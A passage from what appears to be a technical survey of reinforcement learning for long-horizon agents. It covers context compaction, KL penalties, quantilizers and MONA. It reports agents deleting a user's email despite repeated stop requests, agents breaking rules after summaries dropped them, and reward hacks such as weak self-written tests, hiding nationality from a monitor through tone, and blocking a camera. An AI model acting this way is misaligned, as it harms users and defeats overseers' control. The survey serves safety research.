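A better experiment would use an environment with saved states and tasks of 5, 15 and 50 turns whose individual decisions are equally difficult. Researchers would train copies of the same model with the final reward alone, with accurate credit for each turn, with credit from a learned grader, and with that grader's credits shuffled among the turns. They would get the accurate credit by continuing the task many times from each saved state. Each copy would get the same total computation, including any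 used for graders and extra attempts, and a check not used in training would measure success.

If accurate credit helped more as tasks got longer, that would suggest that delayed reward makes training harder. If training with the learned grader's credits worked no better than training with the same credits shuffled, the problem would be the grader, and more step labels of the same quality would not help. If the grader's scores kept rising while success on the separate check fell, the policy would be exploiting the grader.

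## What a policy must remember of its own past actions

A policy chooses each action from its current state, so a past action can influence later ones only if the state records that action or its effects. In many tasks, a policy that ignores its past can do as well as any other. But some tasks, such as sending a reminder exactly once, require a record of past actions, and a policy without one will sometimes fail however well it is trained.

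### When a policy can ignore its past

Suppose the state is Markov and the goal is to maximize an expected sum of step rewards. Take any policy $\pi$ that uses its full history, and define a second policy that sees only the current state and the step number:

$$\bar\pi_t(a \mid s) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(a_t = a \mid s_t = s)$$

In each state, $\bar\pi$ takes each action as often as $\pi$ does on average over the histories that lead there. Both policies start from the same distribution over states. If they are equally likely to be in each state at step $t$, they are also equally likely to take each action there. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the two policies are again equally likely to be in each state at step $t+1$. By induction, they agree at every step:

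$$\Pr\nolimits_{\bar\pi}(s_t = s, a_t = a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

Both policies have the same expected return, because it is the sum of the average rewards at each step, and those depend only on these probabilities. A KL penalty does not change this conclusion if the reference policy also uses only the state, because averaging $\pi$ over histories cannot increase its divergence from the reference. If the task has no fixed end and rewards are discounted, the best policy does not need the step number either.

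Although the two policies take each action with the same frequency at each step, they can still combine those actions into different trajectories.

### Goals that depend on the whole trajectory

Suppose an office agent has to send a reminder exactly once. It visits the same state twice and can send or wait each time. A policy that depends only on this state must send with the same probability $p$ on both visits, so it sends exactly one reminder with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. If the state also includes one bit recording whether the reminder has gone out, a policy can succeed every time.

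An agent with memory could also flip a coin to choose the visit on which it sends the reminder. This policy and the memoryless policy with $p = 0.5$ both send one reminder on average, but the memoryless policy sends none in a quarter of attempts and two in another quarter. A reward per reminder therefore gives both policies the same expected reward, even though only the policy with memory always meets the goal "exactly once".

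An agent that knows the step number can solve this example by sending at the first step and never again. Knowing the step number is not enough when visits are unpredictable. If the two visits fall on two of three steps, with every pair equally likely, the best policy without memory succeeds two thirds of the time.

The general remedy is to add a memory $m_t$ to the state and update it after every action:

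$$m_{t+1} = u(m_t, s_t, a_t)$$

If the final memory determines whether the attempt met the goal, the goal becomes an ordinary reward at the last step. The pair $(s_t, m_t)$ is a Markov state, so the agent needs no other record of its past. Adding the memory makes the state space larger. For example, an agent with a budget of \$100 must track how much is left, which multiplies the number of states by 101 if it spends whole dollars.

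A reward machine is a small automaton that records which stage of a multi-stage goal the policy has reached. It changes stage when certain events occur, and the reward depends on the stage. The instruction "do not delete any email until I approve" needs only two stages, "not approved" and "approved", with a penalty for deleting an email in the first.

A policy whose goal involves risk needs a record of its return so far. Suppose an agent wants the best chance of a total of at least 3 points, and it reaches its last decision with 0 or 2 points equally often. It can take 1 point safely or gamble on a 30% chance of 3. If it doesn't know its total, its best option is to always take the safe point, which succeeds 50% of the time. If it knows its total, it can take the safe point when it has 2 and gamble when it has 0, which succeeds 65% of the time.

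### Late observations and late actions

A robot's camera image may arrive several steps late. If the image shows the arm to the left of a cup, the robot moves right. The next image is also old and still shows the arm on the left, so a robot with no record of its last move will repeat it and overshoot.

The standard solution is to combine the last observed state with the actions taken since. For a delay of $d$ steps, the new state is

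$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\, a_{t-d},\, \dots,\, a_{t-1})$$

When observations arrive $d$ steps late, the last observed state and the $d$ actions taken since then together form a Markov state. When observations are prompt but actions take $d$ steps to have an effect, the Markov state consists of the current state and the $d$ pending actions. A delayed reward makes credit assignment harder but leaves the state Markov.

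The number of augmented states is $|S| \times |A|^d$. With 10 states and 4 actions, a delay of 3 gives 640 augmented states, and a delay of 10 gives more than 10 million. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, also proves that a longer delay lowers the best return an agent can achieve, so better memory cannot fully make up for the delay.

Many of these augmented states are redundant. Suppose a robot in a corridor was last seen at position 4 and has since moved left once and right twice. It is now at position 5, regardless of the order of those moves. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) merges augmented states that imply the same probabilities for the present state. When transitions are certain, at most $|S|$ states remain, so the 640 shrink to 10 or fewer without lowering the best achievable return. A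 standard bound on the data that Q-learning needs then no longer grows with the delay. When transitions are random, exact matches are rare, so the method merges states with similar probabilities. The resulting loss depends on how much the merged states differ in their rewards and transitions.

Another approach predicts the present state and gives the policy only the prediction. Earlier methods predicted one step at a time, so errors built up over the delay. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) uses a transformer to predict all the missing states at once from the last observation and the actions and rewards since then. It reports more accurate predictions and better control of simulated robots. Both approaches still use the past actions, but the policy receives only what those actions imply about the present.

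### Hidden parts of the environment

Delay is a special case of partial observation. When part of the state stays hidden, the agent can keep a belief $b(s)$, the probability of each hidden state given everything it has seen and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') \propto \Pr(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The soup-cooking robot, for example, cannot see salt. If its shaker works 90% of the time, one shake raises the probability that the soup is salted from 0 to 0.9, and this change comes entirely from the robot's own action.

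The belief is a Markov state, so a policy that acts on it needs no further memory. Computing the belief requires a model of the environment. An agent without one can instead keep the full history, which contains all the information that the belief would summarize.

Language-model agents normally condition on their transcript, which lists the reminders sent, the money spent, the commands still pending and the evidence about hidden facts. They need no special memory for these as long as the transcript fits in the context window.

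### How context compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code continue once the transcript grows too long:

1. The agent adds every message, tool call and result to its context until the length reaches a threshold, for example 95% of the window.
2. A language model, often the agent itself, summarizes the work so far.
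3. The system starts a new context with the system prompt and the summary. Some designs also keep the original task and the latest turns.
4. The agent continues from there. The next compaction summarizes this new context, including the old summary.

The full transcript usually stays in storage, but the agent no longer acts on it. Making a fresh summary for every request would be too expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarizing an 800,000-token transcript in 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost \$13 and take 26 minutes per request.

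The summarizer has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. In a known problem from communication theory, one party sends a single message and another must use it to answer a question. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary that can answer a given set of questions is as long as the shortest message that works in this problem. Existing lower bounds on the length of the message therefore also apply to the summary, however capable the summarizer is.

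An agent may need to remember whether an item belongs to a list, for example whether it has already emailed a particular customer. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing membership, needs about 18 kilobytes to cover 15,000 customers with a 1% false-alarm rate. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context, told Anthropic's compaction service that only membership questions would follow, and then asked them. The error rate was close to random guessing and much higher than that of a Bloom filter of the same size. A control experiment traced the errors to the compaction. An agent with a long mailing list should therefore not rely on a prose summary to avoid sending duplicates.

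### Training agents to write better summaries

The quality of the summary affects how many tasks an agent completes. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, July 2026) had the same agent fix software bugs with summaries from different models. The agent solved 49.0% of the tasks with the worst summarizer and 55.5% with the best.

One method trains the agent to write its own summaries. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, the agent writes a summary, then continues with only that summary and the last two turns in context. It can do this up to three times per task. Training uses PPO, and the final task reward applies to every token the agent writes, including the summaries.

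The training software processes each stretch of text between compactions separately, which could distort learning in two ways. Averaging the loss over stretches would give a short summary as much weight as a long stretch of work, so Li and colleagues average over tokens. Placing the final reward at the end of every stretch would make early decisions look closer to the outcome than they were. They correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage by $(\gamma\lambda)^N$, where $N$ is the number of trained tokens in later stretches, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ is the PPO setting for how much to rely on the critic.

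The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by two open models, with compaction allowed during testing:

| | SWE-bench Verified, GLM-4.7-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GLM-4.7-Flash | SWE-bench Verified, GLM-4.5-Air | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Trained without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| Trained with compaction, but not on summary tokens | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
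| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Training on the summary tokens added 4.5 to 7.8 points on Terminal-Bench and less than 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is within the variation between runs for the larger model. The summaries became longer and more detailed during this training, but became shorter when their tokens were left out of it. GLM-4.5-Air also did better with CompactionRL than with ordinary training that used twice the context length and no compaction, which reached 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 22.1% on Terminal-Bench.

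A final reward is a noisy signal for a summary, because many later decisions also affect the outcome. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, published in November, add a more direct signal. A good summary should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, so they measure how far the behaviour moves. Let $h$ be the context before compaction, $\tilde h$ the compacted one, and $y_j$ the tokens that the agent writes until the next compaction. The distortion is

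$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde h, y_{<j}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h, y_{<j})\big)\right]$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for everything since the compaction, including the environment's replies. The summary receives $-D$ as an additional reward. Each later token also receives an additional advantage, the logarithm of its probability given $h$ divided by its probability given $\tilde h$. This trains the agent to act from the summary as it would have acted from the longer context. Cao and Xie's summarizer had a similar goal, but they left the agent itself untrained.

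With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and a context of 32,000 tokens, RECAP solved 62.8% of BrowseComp-Plus questions and 51.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Training on the task reward alone gave 58.2% and 46.8%. A model trained and tested with 128,000 tokens and no compaction reached 63.8% and 55.5%, so compaction still lowered the score on the coding tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, rewarding only the summaries lowered the score from 58.2% to 56.7%, while training only the later actions raised it to 60.3%. Some of the improvement therefore came from agents making better use of the summaries.

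Neither training signal reliably protects a user's instructions. These benchmarks score the finished task, so the agent can omit a prohibition from a summary without losing any reward. RECAP penalizes the omission only if it changes the agent's behaviour before the next compaction. Suppose a user tells the agent halfway through a task not to delete anything, and the agent only reads between the next two compactions. Dropping the instruction at the first compaction may barely change the distortion. At the second, RECAP compares against a context that already lacks the instruction, so nothing restores it.

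### The OpenClaw email deletions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, lost email to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

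The agent began deleting email in bulk. A screenshot shows its user asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 to stop while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Compaction may explain why the deletions began, but not why the agent ignored three new messages. In the standard agent loop that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, the program reads the next user message only after the current series of tool calls ends. That would explain the ignored messages, but her account does not establish that it was the cause.

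### Which instructions survive a summary

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with a simulated inbox, the open model gpt-oss-120b and nearly the same instruction. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted email without approval in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted email in two of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction was therefore the main cause but not the only one, and the request to continue may also have encouraged the agent to act.

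*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolates the cause more cleanly. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After the context was compacted into a summary, they broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% when no rule had been stated. In a subset of the tests, an independent model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Violations occurred in 38% of the cases where the rule was missing and in none where it remained. For one model, Chen also edited the rule out of a summary, and the model then broke it 60% of the time. Putting the rule back reduced violations to zero.

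Compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserves. When the rule came from the user, a memory entry or a tool's output, violations rose by 50, 45 and 33 percentage points, respectively. Models still refused most requests that their safety training covers, such as requests to reveal a customer's social security number. They mainly broke rules set by a particular company, which a model can know only from its context.

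Shorter summaries lose more rules. As Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Wang and colleagues found that the length of the original context matters too. In one set of tool-using sessions, about 90% of instructions survived at 10,000 tokens of context and far fewer at 100,000. Marking an instruction as important or stating it later usually helped, but not enough to make it survive reliably.

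Estimates of the overall loss vary widely. Across Wang and colleagues' tests, only 17% of instructions survived on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% did. Many of Wang and colleagues' contexts were separate conversations on similar topics joined together, with a single instruction at the start, which is probably harder than most real sessions. The real sessions also contained many instructions about what to build, which summaries tend to keep:

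| Kind of instruction in real coding sessions | Share lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarizer may omit prohibitions because it keeps what the agent needs to continue, and the agent can continue without them. A prohibition also often exists only in the conversation, whereas a requirement for the product may be visible in the files.

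Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In one benchmark, agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of these rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth omitted 2.7. The loss also varied widely by model, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.5. Agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules do not explain why they began.

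Benchmark scores hardly reflect any of this. Salle and colleagues tested two models with context windows of about a million tokens, triggering compaction at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and the scores barely changed.

### Which past actions survive

A summary may need to record that the agent has already checked a result, as well as the result itself. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that, among agents that analyse data, most models preserved 92% to 100% of the values they had computed, but some agents kept checking them. With compaction, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 or more tool calls, and none did without it. For one group of agents, 81% of repeated steps checked a value that was still in memory.

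*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of the immediate effect of replacing an agent's raw record with a summary. At each of 590 compactions, the experiment restored the same saved state of a set of simulated apps and let the agent continue from either the recent raw record or the updated summary. The first action was blocked or failed about 11 percentage points more often with the summary, and the rate remained higher over the next four actions.

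Other researchers disagree about whether omissions or false additions do more damage. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 90% of compaction failures to omissions. In one case, an agent had partly verified the right answer, but the summary listed only the other two candidates, and the agent never returned to the right one. The proposed remedy lets the agent continue from the full record while another process writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent used in its next few steps. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points, but the check can miss information that the agent needs only much later.

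Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, instead blame plans that the summarizer invents. Of the 29 summary prompts they surveyed from agent systems, 21 call for decisions or next steps. In summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt, up to 68% of the open to-do items had no source in the environment's replies or the previous summary, compared with 3% of exact identifiers such as names and numbers. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed by carrying out a specific entry in the summary. One user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summarizer recorded the task as sending the whole list, and the agent sent it.

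The two findings can both be true, because the studies used different models and tasks. Min and Chen's agents also always kept the original task in view, which prevents one serious kind of omission. Deleting entries without a source raised the share of tasks their agents solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. But their filter accepts only the environment's replies and the previous summary as sources, so it could delete a valid instruction that the user gave after the original task, unless the system stored that instruction elsewhere.

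### Keeping a separate record

The most effective way to preserve instructions is to store them outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy any standing instructions from every user message into a list and attach the list after each compaction. More than 90% of instructions survived. The agent's choices followed them 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is little better than guessing because each test offered two options. Chen repeated the rule word for word after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero.

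If the user later approves the deletions, the system has to remove the old prohibition from the list or record that it no longer applies. The small model may also fail to recognize an instruction and leave it off the list.

Saving the full transcript to a file is less effective, because the agent has to realize it should look there. Salle and colleagues tried this and found no improvement in task scores. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the score on replicating research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

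The agent's software can keep a record of past actions without involving a language model. It already handles every tool call, so it can store one bit for whether the reminder has gone out, or a list of customers already emailed, and check it before each new message. An email tool can likewise block all deletions until the user has approved. The approval is then part of the environment's state, so compaction cannot remove it.

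## Whether staying close to a reference model still limits harm over many steps

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy in the range where its reward model is accurate, and to keep behaviors rare if the reference model almost never shows them. They can be less confident of both effects as tasks get longer.

A KL limit does restrict how often a policy can cause harm. Suppose the reference policy causes some harm in a fraction $q$ of attempts and the new policy in a fraction $p$. Sorting trajectories into harmful and harmless ones cannot increase the divergence between the two policies, so

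$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

If the reference policy causes some harm once in a million attempts, one decision with the 0.19 nats of divergence from the earlier example can raise that rate to at most 2%. Ten such decisions can raise it to at most 17%, and after 72, the limit no longer rules out causing the harm on every attempt. A fixed limit on divergence per decision therefore protects less as the horizon grows. A fixed limit on total divergence avoids this problem but can still fail for other reasons.

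### Rare outcomes with extreme rewards

Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives 1,000 points to an outcome that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 attempts. Raising its probability to 1 in 100 costs

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.9999} \approx 0.036 \text{ nats}$$

and adds 9.9 points to the expected reward. If another mistake is worth a million points and occurs once in 100 million attempts, raising its probability to 1 in 100,000 adds about 10 points and costs only 0.00006 nats. The gain is the same, but the larger mistake is far cheaper to exploit.

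*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$, some distribution has an expected reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference as small as we like. This is not possible with an exponential tail. Suppose the probability of exceeding 1,000 points were 1 in 10,000. The probability of exceeding a million would then be $10^{-4000}$, and raising it to 1 in 100,000 would add about 10 points to the expected reward and 0.09 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the probability of exceeding 1,000 points to 1 in 100 would add about as much reward but only 0.04 nats.

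To apply the theorem to policies, they model text generation as a decision process in which transitions are certain and the return depends only on the final state, which is the finished text. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of trajectories that score above it to $c/t$, where $c$ is the desired gain.
2. Scale all trajectories above the threshold by one factor and all those below it by another. The expected reward rises by about $c$ or more, and the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows.
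3. Build a policy that produces exactly these trajectories, which is possible because transitions are certain.

Kwa and colleagues write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. If only the error is heavy-tailed, the expected reward can grow without limit while the expected true value stays no higher than the reference model's. The divergence in this proof is the total over the trajectory, so even a strict limit on that total does not prevent this.

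A coding agent in a deterministic sandbox also fits this model if its state is the full transcript. In a random environment, the third step can fail because a policy cannot control random outcomes. The result still matters there if the agent can trigger the error through its own actions. A pass/fail reward avoids the problem because it has no extreme values, but bounding the reward can create a different error. For example, if a trading agent's reward is cut off at a fixed profit or loss, the agent has no incentive to keep a loss from growing far beyond that limit.

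The penalty works much better when $V$ and $X$ are independent and both have light tails. The optimal policy weights outcomes by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} e^{X/\beta}$, so it favors high true value just as it would without the error. If both are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy raises the mean of each by 2, at a KL divergence of 4 nats from the reference model, so half of the apparent improvement is real. If the optimum exists for every $\beta$ and $V$ has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit.

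Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used the larger one to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The random sequences gave ambiguous results, but the scores for Llama's text were close to normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. These 2024 findings are about two text reward models, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

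A reward model with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe to optimize, because its errors may depend on the true value. If it makes large errors only on mediocre outputs, those outputs get the highest scores, even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some form of dependence explains why true quality fell after too much optimization in earlier experiments. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked.

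### Small changes in actions and large changes in states

A small change in behavior can also lead to very different situations when an agent repeats it. Suppose the reference policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, and the new policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The divergence between them at any one step is only 0.0014 nats, but over 1,000 steps, the share of attempts with a mistake rises from 10% to 63%. If the two policies behave identically after a mistake, the total divergence is 0.89 nats, an average of less than 0.001 per step.

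In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy for a simulated insulin pump on a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The new policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, for almost any penalty on a discounted average of the differences between action distributions, there are tasks where a policy can improve the penalized objective while lowering the true reward.

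They propose penalizing changes in the state-action occupancy $d_\pi(s,a)$, which DMPO also constrains. Suppose the reward used for training, $\tilde R$, has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward $R$ on the reference policy's states and actions. Let $\Delta$ be the improvement over the reference policy in average reward per step, measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. If the new policy visits only state-action pairs that the reference policy also visits, then

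$$\Delta_{R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\tilde R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi \,\|\, d_{\text{ref}})}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\left[\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a measured improvement of 1 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1, the true improvement is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

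The $\chi^2$ divergence grows much faster than KL when a policy makes a rare event common. Raising an outcome's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 gives a $\chi^2$ divergence of 0.98, compared with 0.036 nats of KL. Applying the penalty to occupancies is not enough if it still uses KL, because Kwa and colleagues' result also applies to KL between occupancies. The $\chi^2$ bound requires rewards with finite variance.

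The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four simulated tasks. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
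| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| $\chi^2$ on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty in all four tasks, and by a wide margin on the glucose task. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model to write single responses, where the two penalties are equivalent because the task has only one decision.

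An occupancy penalty is harder to compute than a penalty on action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and update it along with the policy. An agent whose state is its full transcript does not need this network, because the transition probabilities cancel and the ratio of occupancies is a product of action-probability ratios. But this penalty does not distinguish an unusual choice of words from an unusual deletion of files. To penalize only changes to files and accounts, a developer has to define a state that includes the files and accounts but not the wording.

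### When the reference model is an imitation

For language models, the reference is often a model trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator is unsure and takes it 1% of the time. A policy that copies the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people.

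The uncertainty is largest in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns some weight to every computable explanation of human behavior and more weight to simpler ones. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event happens for the first time, and then maximize the agent's reward. Data from before the event can't rule this out.

If describing this switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator assigns the explanation a probability of about $2^{-20}$. A policy can then follow that explanation with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about $20 \ln 2$, or 14 nats, and this bound does not grow with the time remaining. More training data helps only by increasing the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened, and that complexity grows extremely slowly.

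They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The trained agent played a teacher, the original model played a student, and the agent earned up to 1 point for the positive sentiment of each student reply. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which earned 0.5 points per exchange, and because these exchanges were short, more of them fit within the 256 tokens. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which the reference model predicted more silence.

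GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the trained agent's 85% of the time with a total divergence budget of 10 nats and 89% of the time with 20 nats. Making conversations longer with the same total budget lowered the divergence per token, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. This is direct evidence that a small divergence per token can be misleading. However, the evidence comes from a handful of training runs on one artificial task, and the worst the agent did was ignore the student.

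Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. The probability left over goes to asking a person for help. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the cautious model gives it zero. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this model is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people. The drawbacks are that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask for help, and that nobody knows how to compute such a model efficiently.

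### Quantilal policies

Another approach limits how much more often a policy reaches any state than the reference policy does. It extends quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 for single decisions. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by estimated reward and samples from the top fraction, such as the top 1%. Sampling from the top 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely, so any hidden harm is, in expectation, at most 100 times what the reference policy would cause.

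For a Markov decision process, suppose each state has an unknown harm that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the reference policy. A quantilal policy maximizes expected reward minus $\eta$ times the expected harm, assuming the worst possible distribution of harm. The worst case puts all of it in the state whose frequency has risen by the largest factor, which gives the objective

$$\max_\pi\ \left\{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[R(s)] - \eta \max_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\text{ref}}(s)}\right\}$$

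where $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time spent in state $s$. In the example of the 1,000-point mistake, raising its probability by a factor of 100 adds 9.9 points and raises the penalty by $99\eta$, so it pays only if $\eta$ is below 0.1. For the million-point mistake, the probability rises by a factor of 1,000, so exploiting it pays only if $\eta$ is below about 0.01. Rarer mistakes are less attractive under this penalty, whereas under KL they can be more attractive.

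A quantilal policy can be Markov, meaning that it uses only the current state and the step number, because its objective depends only on how often it visits each state. The same is true of a policy that maximizes a sum of step rewards. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, though, a quantilal policy may have to choose actions at random. It also protects only against harms that add up over states.

For a single decision, the quantilizer can sample from the best options, but an agent in an environment may have no way to reach only the best states. In the earlier choice between a safe point and a gamble that pays 3 points 30% of the time, the top 15% of outcomes are all winning gambles, but no policy can produce only those. If $\eta$ is above 0.05, the quantilal policy gambles half the time, like the reference policy. If $\eta$ is below 0.05, it always takes the safe point.

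*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) solves the general problem with a linear program. Its variables are the frequencies of each state-action pair, and its constraints ensure that some policy can produce those frequencies in the environment. Dividing each pair's frequency by its state's frequency then gives the policy. The program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but the developer must list every state and know the transitions, the rewards and the reference policy's state frequencies. This is possible for a small gridworld but not for an agent that acts on long transcripts.

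### Myopic optimization with approval

A policy can also avoid some reward hacking without staying close to a reference. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacks that require at least two steps. For example, an agent might write weak tests and later earn a high reward for code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the test-writing step credit for the later reward.

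Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\ \big[r(s,a) + A(s,a)\big]$$

The approval $A$ allows the agent to learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. The agent has no training incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer about the current action.

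In two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards at each step. In the first, the test-writing task, ordinary training produced correct but overly simple tests, then code that passed them but failed better tests. Training with MONA earned less of the measured reward but produced code that did better on the held-out tests.

In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application, with a monitor penalizing any mention of the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to reveal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for applicants of some nationalities. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced this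 agent's accuracy but hardly affected MONA's.

Both tasks had only two steps, so a gridworld tested longer horizons. The agent was meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the episode. With a short optimization horizon and accurate approval, the agent did this. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for both boxes. When approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the hack.

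The overseer must not base approval on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task, the agent again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality. This requirement conflicts with methods that assign credit by continuing a task from saved states, since those methods reward an action for its observed consequences.

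With MONA, the agent also misses good strategies that the overseer does not understand. MONA cannot prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected test answers, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems and recommended better monitoring first.

### Reward hacking in 2026 experiments

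Recent results confirm that a KL penalty is an unreliable defense against reward hacking, though most come from experiments with single responses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with KL penalty weights from zero to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the policies showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

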